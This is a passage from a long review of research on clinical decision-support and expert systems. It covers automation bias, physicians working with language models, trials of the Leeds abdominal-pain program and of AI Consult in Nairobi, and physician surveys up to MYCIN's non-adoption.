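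The kind of task also mattered. Experiments in which people chose among options showed losses on average (g = −0.27). Experiments in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain (g = 0.19), but it could have been due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from these experiments. Most decisions that physicians and pilots make with expert systems are choices among options.

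### Experiments with language models

The meta-analysis stops in mid-2023, so it contains little about people working with large language models. The first well-known experiment with physicians fitted its pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of diagnostic cases. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

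Later results have been better for the physicians. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients, for instance whether to start a treatment or order another test. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

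In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and a version of GPT assess each case independently. The program then wrote a comparison showing where they agreed and differed, similar to the display Amin and colleagues recommended to limit double counting. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the program went first, against 75% with conventional resources. The program alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The experiment had no group with ordinary access to GPT, so it can't show how much the comparison itself contributed.

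Both 2025 experiments gave physicians a model that was usually right. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group saw correct ChatGPT advice on six cases and scored 84.9%. The other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six and scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. No group worked without advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Still, the training did not enable the physicians to catch all the errors.

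People without medical training benefited much less from the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever methods they normally would. Participants often left important facts out of their messages or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. MYCIN's fixed questions had at least ensured that the program received the facts it needed.

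In these experiments, physicians assisted by a model performed about as well as the model alone, but never clearly better. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones make fewer errors, so physicians have fewer to correct.

### Explanations, stated confidence and a first answer

An explanation is useful only if it helps people to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. The explanation was a coloured overlay marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the program. Some clinicians received advice from a deliberately biased program, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too often in patients over 80.

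| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without advice |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have exposed the biased model, because the overlay often marked areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

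In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), online workers classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from a program about as accurate as they were. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the program's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of explanations across the literature as mixed and inconsistent, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no reliable effect on how well people and programs did together. According to *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), explanation is no longer a main focus of research on AI in healthcare.

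Displaying the program's confidence has a better record. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people working with a program that did this performed better than either the people or the program alone, and adding explanations brought no further improvement. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, tested a confidence display on a potentially fatal decision. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a program that advised them on ice building up on the wings or tail. Wing ice and tail ice call for opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make an aircraft stall. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall. The others saw its current confidence, and they had significantly fewer stalls and more often reversed a response that was not working.

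Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration*, report a less successful experiment, in which online workers predicted people's incomes. Seeing the program's confidence level helped them judge when to trust it but did not make their predictions more accurate. This was probably because the workers and the program had trouble with the same cases, so the workers could seldom correct the program when it was unsure. Displaying confidence therefore helps most when the person has a separate source of information, as the pilots did in the behaviour of their aircraft. The confidence level must also be accurate, and a program that does not detect that a case is unusual may display high confidence in a wrong answer.

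The blood-bank experiments seem to support making people answer before they see the program's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested two similar measures, making people wait for the advice and making them request it. As a group, the three measures led people to accept wrong advice less often than ordinary explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a practical problem for a program that busy staff can ignore.

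Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found the corresponding drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the program's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less willing to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In Everett and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians who answered before the model did scored lower than the other group, but the difference was not significant.

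Answering first thus seems to make people rely more on their own judgement in general, which helps if the program is often wrong and hurts if it is usually right. Besides changing the order, AIDA commented on particular steps in the technologist's own analysis, which gave her a reason to reconsider a step rather than a rival answer to accept or reject. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* applies a related idea to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sivaraman and colleagues had 25 physicians think aloud over complex cases while a program offered separate pieces of information, or cues, such as unusual features of the patient or what other clinicians had done. Different cues prompted different responses, including considering alternatives and resolving contradictions in the case. The experiment examined how physicians reasoned and did not test whether their patients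 would do better.

### Students, professionals and low stakes

Skitka's participants were undergraduates earning course credit, with a few minutes of practice on an invented task. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether professionals would do better, using airline pilots in a simulator of a modern automated cockpit. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that the experimenters had set up for them to notice. When a false message indicated an engine fire, every pilot who dealt with it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered seeing signs of fire that had not been there.

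Complacency is a failure to check automation while other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, similarly concluded that it affects both beginners and experts and that practice alone does not remove it.

Experience does help in some tasks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct grade in about 80% of cases. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20%, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced in 45%, so even the most experienced lost nearly half of their accuracy. Experiments on students are therefore a fair guide to whether professionals will make an error, but they predict its frequency poorly.

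The low stakes of these experiments are harder to allow for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Imposing similar accountability on the professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and careful people may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Imposed accountability may have affected the pilots less than the students because the pilots already felt responsible.

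Laboratory experiments also make failure unusually common. The students' aid failed at 12 of 100 events, the flight planner failed in one case of four, and the altered ChatGPT advice was wrong in half of the cases. Researchers need many errors because each participant is available for only a few hours. A program in daily use may be right for weeks, and a person who has seen it succeed hundreds of times may check it less than anyone in these experiments did. But clinicians who use a program for months can learn which kinds of case it gets wrong, which a participant who sees six or nine cases has little chance to do.

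## Trials of decision support in hospitals and clinics

A clinical trial of decision support compares patients whose clinicians have a program with patients whose clinicians do not. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets the program, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. They often assign doctors or whole clinics rather than patients (cluster randomisation), because a doctor who learns something from the program's advice on one patient will remember it when treating the next. A cheaper design compares the same hospitals before and after they install the program, but any other change in the meantime, such as new staff, can look like an effect of the program.

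### Eight English hospitals, before and after

The largest early study used the cheaper before-and-after design to test the Leeds program for abdominal pain, which in 1971 had diagnosed more accurately than senior clinicians. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes the program's introduction in eight English hospitals. (Adams, an emergency consultant at Leeds, is not the Adams who analysed certainty factors.) More than 250 doctors took part and saw 16,737 patients, 4,075 before the computers arrived and 12,662 afterwards.

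The program ran on small computers such as the Apple IIe and compared each patient's findings with the records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The doctor who saw the patient first was usually more junior than the registrars in the 1971 study.

| | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% | < 0.001 |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% | < 0.001 |
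| Appendix already perforated at operation, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% | < 0.001 |
| Decision that delayed necessary surgery by a day or otherwise endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% | < 0.001 |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% | 0.34 |

Part of the rise in the first row came from doctors writing something down. A missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of patients without one fell from 14.0% to 2.0%. Among patients for whom the first doctor did name a diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to about 67%. Filling in the blanks therefore explains roughly a third of the improvement. (The paper's figures for correct, wrong and missing diagnoses do not quite add up to 100%, so this is approximate.)

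The perforation figures also contain an error. The reported rate for the later period is 11.5%, but the reported count, 166 of 1,611 patients, gives 10.3%. A count of 186 would give 11.5%, so one digit is probably wrong. The rate fell by about half with either count. Operations that found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 a year to 174.

The abstract lists a 22% fall in mortality among the improvements, but the evidence for it is weak. Mortality fell from 1.20% (about 49 deaths) to 0.92% (about 116 deaths). If the program had made no difference to mortality, a gap at least this large would have occurred by chance about one time in three. Researchers would need about 21,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, even before allowing for differences between doctors. Deaths linked to a serious error of management fell significantly (p = 0.04), but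 that result is based on only about seven deaths before and five after.

The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases for which the researchers had both that diagnosis and the final one. This was far below the 91.8% recorded at Leeds in 1971 and only slightly above the first doctors' accuracy in the later period. The program's and the doctors' figures cover different sets of patients, because doctors often did not run cases they thought obvious through the program, but the figures provide no evidence that the doctors and the program together did better than the program alone.

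Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, object that the hospitals followed different protocols and that Adams and colleagues should not have pooled what were in effect eight separate studies. Adams and colleagues had argued that random assignment of patients would have been unnatural because the program was meant to educate doctors. They also found similar improvements in each hospital that had earlier figures for comparison, which makes a local coincidence an unlikely explanation. However, the package included much more than a computer, and the consistent results do not show which part of it helped.

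### What the paper forms contributed

Doctors recorded their findings on a structured form that listed the symptoms and signs to look for. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to separate the effects of the form, the computer, and feedback about their performance. One group used only the form, and the others used it with the computer, with feedback, or with both.

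With forms alone, the first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With forms and computers it reached 64.8%, and with forms, computers and feedback every hospital averaged at least 68%. Doctors with only paper forms therefore gained 11 percentage points, compared with 19 for those who also had computers. In Adams and colleagues' regression analysis, forms and computers contributed about equally. The paper's text gives no accuracy for doctors with forms and feedback but no computer, the group that would best show whether feedback could have replaced the program.

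Wellwood and colleagues published another trial of the Leeds program in 1992. Liu and colleagues considered 15 studies for their review of effects on patients and accepted only this one, because almost all the others lacked random assignment. They describe it as a randomised trial of 40 doctors in four groups. Their recalculated results follow, with perforations and unnecessary operations given as shares of all patients in the group, not only of those with appendicitis.

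| What the doctors had | Patients | Appendicitis recognised at first diagnosis | Admitted | Perforated appendix | Unnecessary operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,610 | 29 of 102 (28%) | 42.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 39 of 92 (42%) | 38.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Forms and program | 986 | 35 of 73 (48%) | 38.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Forms, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 26 of 57 (46%) | 34.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

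Only the difference in admissions was clearly larger than chance would produce (p < 0.001). After Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the p-values were 0.07 for recognising appendicitis, 0.19 for perforations and 0.46 for unnecessary operations.

The trial's patients were almost certainly also counted in the 1986 study. The trial's group without a tool had 1,610 patients and 689 admissions. Adams and colleagues list 1,611 patients and 689 admissions at one of their hospitals, Whipps Cross in London, before the computer arrived. The trial's other three groups total 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, exactly the Whipps Cross totals for the later period. The group without a tool therefore seems to consist of patients from the earlier period, not patients of randomly chosen doctors, although Liu and colleagues classed the groups as simultaneous.

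If so, only the comparisons among the three groups with forms are randomised, and they provide little evidence that the program helped. Adding its output to the forms did not change admissions, and the increase in recognition of appendicitis could easily be due to chance. Admissions were lower in the group with monthly feedback meetings, but the difference would barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance even if all the doctors had been alike. The trial did not fully test the program's advice, because doctors who had the computer used it in 50% of eligible cases, and its output was available before they made their diagnosis in only 39%.

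Sutton, a critic of the research on computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain, accepted in 1989 that patients had fared better after hospitals introduced the system. He attributed much of the effect to structured forms and some to feedback, and wanted future work to concentrate on those. He also tested the program at three Scottish hospitals and reported in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) that it was right in 48–59% of cases, an amended version in 56–62%, and clinicians in 65%. Such a program could still improve diagnosis if it made junior doctors examine patients more thoroughly, but a paper form can do the same. Liu and colleagues estimated, based partly on the equipment and prices of the time, that a paper checklist was likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer program.

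The case for the computer is a little better than that ratio suggests. Adams and colleagues thought the whole package had created a climate in which inexperienced doctors wanted to do the work properly. It is hard to say whether those doctors would have completed the forms as carefully if the data had not been going into a computer.

A much later randomised trial in four Swiss emergency departments tested a commercial diagnostic program on adults with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as general weakness. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* describes the trial's design. The researchers followed patients for 14 days and looked for signs that the first diagnosis had been wrong or incomplete. Hautz and colleagues, who published the main results in 2025, found such signs in 18% of patients whether or not the doctor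 had used the program.

### After the researchers left

In an early report on 552 patients, *Human and Computer-aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the Leeds group (de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks, 1974) again found the program more accurate than the senior clinicians, by 91.5% to 81.2%. But the clinicians improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and operations that found nothing became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their old levels.

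One explanation is that the clinicians lost the feedback they had during the trial, when they kept learning whether they had been right and had to describe each patient's signs in the exact terms that the computer required. De Dombal and colleagues preferred this explanation. Another is that the clinicians may have come to depend on the program and lost skill, so they diagnosed less well without it.

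The evidence favours lost feedback over lost skill. If the clinicians had lost skill, they should have ended up worse than they started, but the figures moved back towards the earlier levels and, as far as the report shows, not past them. The clinicians also had little opportunity to become dependent on the computer, because the researchers withheld its diagnoses from them for the 304 patients of 1971, who were presumably among the 552.

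Feedback does not always have such a large effect. *Ethical issues in implementation research* (Hutton, Eccles and Grimshaw, 2008) summarises NEXUS, a British trial that tried to reduce unnecessary X-rays of the spine and knee in 247 general practices. Short educational reminders cut requests by about 20%, whereas reports on the practices' performance cut them by about 1%. Learning within days whether one's diagnosis was right may work better than a report on past requests. The Leeds clinicians also knew that researchers were watching them, which can improve anyone's work for a while. That attention also ended with the trial.

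The results of a Polish colonoscopy study look more like lost skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres that had introduced a program for spotting polyps on the video image. It covered 1,443 examinations, all done without the program, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of those after.

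In this study, the doctors' unaided performance fell below its starting point, as it would if they had stopped searching the image as hard themselves. They still used the program on other days, so the result applies to people who alternate between working with and without help, unlike in Leeds, where the trial had ended. The study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Reduced attention or a loss of skill could each cause doctors to miss adenomas on days without the program. But three months is a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire, so a change of attention seems at least as likely.

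Researchers could separate the explanations by taking the program away from some doctors while still telling them how their cases turned out, which neither study did. If those doctors continued to perform as well, feedback would have been responsible for the improvement.

### What clinicians do and what happens to patients

By the 2000s there were enough trials to review together. Haynes and Wilczynski (2010), in *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance*, summarise a 2005 review of 100 trials, 87 of them randomised, by Garg and colleagues from their research unit at McMaster University in Canada. Only 52 of the trials measured any effect on patients' health, and seven of those (13%) found a statistically significant benefit. Most of the 52 measured intermediate quantities such as blood pressure or cholesterol, which matter to patients mainly because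 they predict later illness.

The same review found much better results for clinicians' behaviour, such as whether they ordered a recommended test or prescribed the right dose. *Effects of Computerized Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Kruse and Ehrbar, 2020) reports that the review found improvements in 64% of studies. An earlier review, from 1998, found them in 66%, and one from 2011 in 57%.

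Counting significant results is a crude method. If the programs had no effect on patients and each trial tested one outcome, chance would produce one or two favourable results among the 52 trials, fewer than the seven found. Most of the trials were also too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that the programs don't help patients.

Kruse and Ehrbar's own count is more favourable, with better outcomes for patients in 22 of 36 articles, but it deserves little weight. They counted patients' satisfaction with a tool and improved communication between doctor and patient as better outcomes. One of the 22 entries describes a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs in which the researchers stopped one treatment early because it caused more heart failure, which is a finding about the drugs and not about decision support. One of the articles that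 did report deaths describes a trial of an intensive-care tool that staff used little, with mortality of 14% in one group and 15% in the other.

Kwan and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, measured the size of the effects instead of counting successes. Across 108 studies, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported whether patients then reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

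An invented example shows why a program can change treatment much more than it changes patients' outcomes. Suppose a recommended treatment prevents a stroke in one of every 20 people who receive it. If a program brings the treatment to 5.8 more patients in every 100, it prevents about 0.3 strokes per 100 patients. That would be well worth having from cheap software in a large health service. But if 10% of patients would otherwise have had a stroke, a trial would need more than 150,000 patients in each group to detect the reduction reliably. The small effects on patients in the reviews are therefore about what one would expect whether the programs help patients modestly or not at all.

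A British trial called DREAM shows the pattern within one study. It tested a computerised diabetes register, with automatic patient recall and prompts for clinicians, in 58 general practices. Hutton and colleagues report that the odds of a recorded foot check were nearly twice as high in practices with the system, and the odds of recorded dietary advice were nearly three times as high. Average cholesterol was slightly lower, but blood sugar control, blood pressure and patients' reports of their own health did not differ.

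### Programs that doctors did not open

COGENT (Computerised Guidelines Evaluation in the North of England) was a cluster-randomised trial in general practice whose investigators included Eccles and Grimshaw. It tested a program that gave advice based on clinical guidelines for asthma in adults and for angina, which is chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. Practices given the guideline for one condition served as the comparison group for the other. Every practice therefore received a guideline, and enthusiasm for a new program would affect both groups alike.

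The investigators included only practices where at least half of the doctors said they already used the computer to view records and prescribe. They collected data from electronic and paper records and surveyed patients by post before and after the program was introduced. Use of the program was low, and they found no significant effect on how often patients consulted, on prescribing or other aspects of care, or on quality of life.

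This result helps a health service judge whether installing such a program improves care. It provides almost no evidence about whether the advice was good, because few doctors saw it. In a randomised trial, researchers normally analyse all doctors in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they use the program. Comparing only the doctors who chose to open it would mix the effect of the advice with any effect of their being keener or less busy than their colleagues.

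Use of the programs for abdominal pain also fell once the researchers' enthusiasm wore off. Liu and colleagues found usage rates from 10% to 77% of eligible cases. Both figures concern the 1986 project. The 77% is the rate for its paper forms, and the 10% is the rate to which computer use fell, from 64%, at one participating centre. Across the project, the program produced an answer in about three quarters of the cases in which the researchers encouraged doctors to use it, but doctors operated the computer themselves in 44.5% of cases and a research assistant did so in almost 30%.

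Speed affected how often doctors used a program. In 1982, another program for abdominal pain took six minutes per patient when doctors had to reach it through a terminal and a telephone line, and they used it in 15% of cases. In 1991, a version for personal computers took two minutes, and a different group of doctors used it in 44% of cases.

In 1987, seven health districts in north-west England tried the Leeds approach after good reports from elsewhere. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two still used it routinely after 12 months. Benefits that depend on a paid assistant and an interested consultant may not last in hospitals without them.

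### Language-model advice in Nairobi

AI Consult, built by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, runs inside the electronic record, so it does not depend on clinicians opening it. It sends the clinician's notes to a language model made by OpenAI and displays a warning when the model finds a likely error. This makes it a critiquing system, like the one that helped blood-bank technologists in the 1990s. Most of its users are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and see patients on their own.

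Two studies by different teams have tested AI Consult. One of them, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the program. It was a quality-improvement study by staff of Penda Health, Nairobi County and OpenAI. OpenAI reports that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

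Two of the three organisations had made the product, so the results call for some caution. Liu and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of accuracy, was three times as high for abdominal pain programs when their own developers evaluated them. The study's headline figures are for errors of diagnosis and treatment, which are faults in what clinicians do, so they should be compared with the 5.8 points in Kwan's review rather than the 0.3.

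The later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a cluster-randomised trial with patients' recovery as its main outcome. The researchers worked mainly at the KEMRI–Wellcome Trust research programme in Nairobi, the University of Birmingham and the health organisation PATH. Three were Penda employees, and none listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which then used the model GPT-4o. A panel of experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

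Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the program and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (p = 0.13).

The uneven distribution of patients across clinics can explain why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. The trial randomized clinicians rather than patients, so the balance between the groups varied by clinic. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the program and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often in the clinics where most patients were in the program's group, the raw totals make the program look worse than it is. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics,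 but it also makes the estimate depend on a statistical model, which is another reason not to infer a benefit from a result that chance could explain.

The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit within two weeks is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the program. The odds of a favourable rating were about 70% higher on each. The experts were judging what clinicians had written down, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better medicine. The specific decisions the researchers tracked barely changed. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the program and 79% without it, and there was no significant difference in the diagnosis of high blood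 pressure or of malnutrition in children.

Clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. The panel examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their choice unjustified in 72% of cases. So the trial, like COGENT, tested the advice only to the extent that clinicians used it, although in this trial they had at least received it.

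Agweyu and colleagues found a small financial saving in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model cost about four US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

Penda's clinics already had regular audits, peer review and feedback on performance, which seem to have produced much of the improvement in the English hospitals, so the program had less left to improve. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could pass on what they had learned, which would make the groups more alike. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths among all the patients in the trial, and reviewers attributed none of them to the program. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. Two colleagues of the researchers estimated from simulations that detecting a modest effect on such events would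 require more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that some months after the trial ended, a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. She credits AI Consult with making her take it seriously, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home, and he might well have seemed fine two weeks later. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens, or how often an alert sends a healthy child to a specialist.

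Few other trials have given language-model advice to clinicians treating real patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan, by Takayama and colleagues (2025), in which notes drafted by a model and checked by clinicians were better than notes clinicians wrote alone. They also cite two randomised trials of chatbots from 2026. Tao and colleagues tested one meant to ease the move from primary care to a specialist, and Li and colleagues tested one for primary care that they had designed with members of the community. GPT-4o, the model used in the Nairobi trial, was well behind the best available models by the time the results came out a year later. A newer model would probably give better advice, but the clinicians in Nairobi did not fully use most of the good advice they received.

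## Surveys and fieldwork on users, experts and the upkeep of rules

Trials measure how often clinicians leave a program unopened or reject its good advice, but seldom show why. To find the reasons, researchers have surveyed users about what they want and observed how people build and update expert systems. Surveys are cheap, but they record only what people think they would do. Fieldwork follows a few projects closely, so its conclusions may not hold elsewhere.

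### What physicians wanted in 1980

The MYCIN team had long believed that physicians would reject a program that could not explain its advice, but had no data to support this. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about this. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on computing in medicine and filled in the questionnaire before the course began. The other 61 responded to a random mailing to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41%.

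The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). These are seven of them:

| A program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
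| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

On average, physicians wanted explanations and did not insist on perfect accuracy, but they disagreed widely about accuracy. The answers on diagnosis had a standard deviation of 1.31, which is possible only if at least one physician in eight thought that a program should never get a diagnosis wrong.

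The questionnaire also listed 17 unwelcome effects that such programs might have. The physicians thought only three likely: more government control of medicine, patients blaming the program for errors, and higher costs. They were most confident that the programs would not waste their time. Few are likely to have had experience with such programs, since 46% had never used a computer.

People who sign up for a course on medical computing are probably keener on it than their colleagues, and they had more favourable expectations than the physicians who answered by post. Another 88 physicians never returned the mailed form. Teach and Shortliffe caution in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, but in their recommendations they say there is no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey. It is safer to follow the footnote when interpreting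 the findings on expectations. The findings on requirements may generalise better, because academics, private practitioners and the other groups rated the requirements similarly.

Half of the course's participants filled in the form again afterwards. Having learned more about the programs, they demanded more of them, and their average rating of the requirements had risen from 0.44 to 0.72. Their expectations had not changed significantly.

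Physicians' high rating of explanations is evidence that they want them, but laboratory experiments have since found that explanations do little to help people reject wrong advice. Physicians may still want explanations for other reasons, such as having to justify a treatment to the patient.

### Staff who already had a system

*Evaluation of User Acceptance of a Clinical Expert System* (Gardner and Lundsgaarde, 1994) reports a survey of users of HELP, a computer system that had grown over about 20 years at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. HELP stored laboratory results, nurses' notes and other records, and its inference engine checked them continuously and gave warnings, for example when a drug conflicted with a patient's allergies. In 1989 and 1990, 246 of 360 physicians (68%) and 374 of 960 nurses (39%) returned questionnaires. The physicians' forms carried their names, which let the researchers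 remind those who had not replied. This may also have made the physicians' answers more polite, especially as Gardner had helped to develop HELP.

The physicians and nurses both considered decision support useful, and the physicians did not feel that it reduced their power to decide. But the physicians were much more concerned than the nurses that computers would lead to closer monitoring of their work, a concern similar to the fear of government control in 1980.

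When the physicians ranked HELP's functions, 132 put access to laboratory results first and 20 put drug alerts first. Among nurses the figures were 177 and 24. Staff therefore most valued a function that requires no expert reasoning. They opened HELP many times a day for results, which probably helped its warnings reach them, whereas MYCIN offered only advice.

Age, specialty and general experience with computers did not predict satisfaction with HELP, but regular users were more satisfied than occasional ones. Gardner and Lundsgaarde conclude that experience with the system is the best way to overcome resistance. Regular users may instead have been more satisfied because they got more out of it. Many of them worked in intensive care, where HELP automatically recorded readings from monitors and infusion pumps. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

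In the written comments, nurses consistently complained that the system was slow, although it retrieved a laboratory result in less than four seconds on average. They also complained of breakdowns. The system was available 99.6% of the time, but that still left about 35 hours a year without it.

A more recent survey in Thailand, *Factors Influencing Health Workers’ Acceptance of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, also found favourable attitudes. Its 89 participants, who included medical students, watched a video of a proposed program for preventive care. Seventy of them (79%) said they would use it, 18 had reservations and one refused. Such intentions are a poor predictor of use. People watching a video don't have patients waiting, and in the COGENT trial even practices that were used to computers made little use of the program being tested.

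### Why MYCIN stayed off the wards

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book, explains why the program never entered routine use. Two of the team's specialists in infectious disease, Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford. Money to extend the rules to other infections was hard to find, and the team had become more interested in studying the program's flaws as computer science problems than in installing it. The team might still have gone ahead, because the program worked and a trial would have taken little extra effort, but they were sure that physicians would not use it.

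The panel that criticised antibiotic treatment in 1972 had found a need, but most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and did not feel that need themselves.

A consultation also took too long. The physician had to find a free terminal, log on and answer questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine that paused between questions when it was busy, so a session could last 30 minutes or even an hour. The team considered a link to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources, and doubted that a research machine could provide reliable service anyway. Giving MYCIN its own computer would have required them to adapt the code to a different programming environment, which did not interest them.

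Physicians could not volunteer information, so even one who knew the crucial fact about a patient had to wait for the program to ask for it. The designers had chosen backward chaining largely because it let the program ask for answers of one or two words, so it never had to interpret a free description of the patient. A visiting researcher, Alain Bonnet, built an addition called BAOBAB that accepted such descriptions, but it never worked well enough to include. Language models can now interpret them.

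MYCIN's builders explain their decision candidly, but they based it on a prediction and never saw a physician on a ward turn the program down. Later experience with abdominal pain programs supports their prediction, because doctors used a faster version more often.

### What the team changed in ONCOCIN

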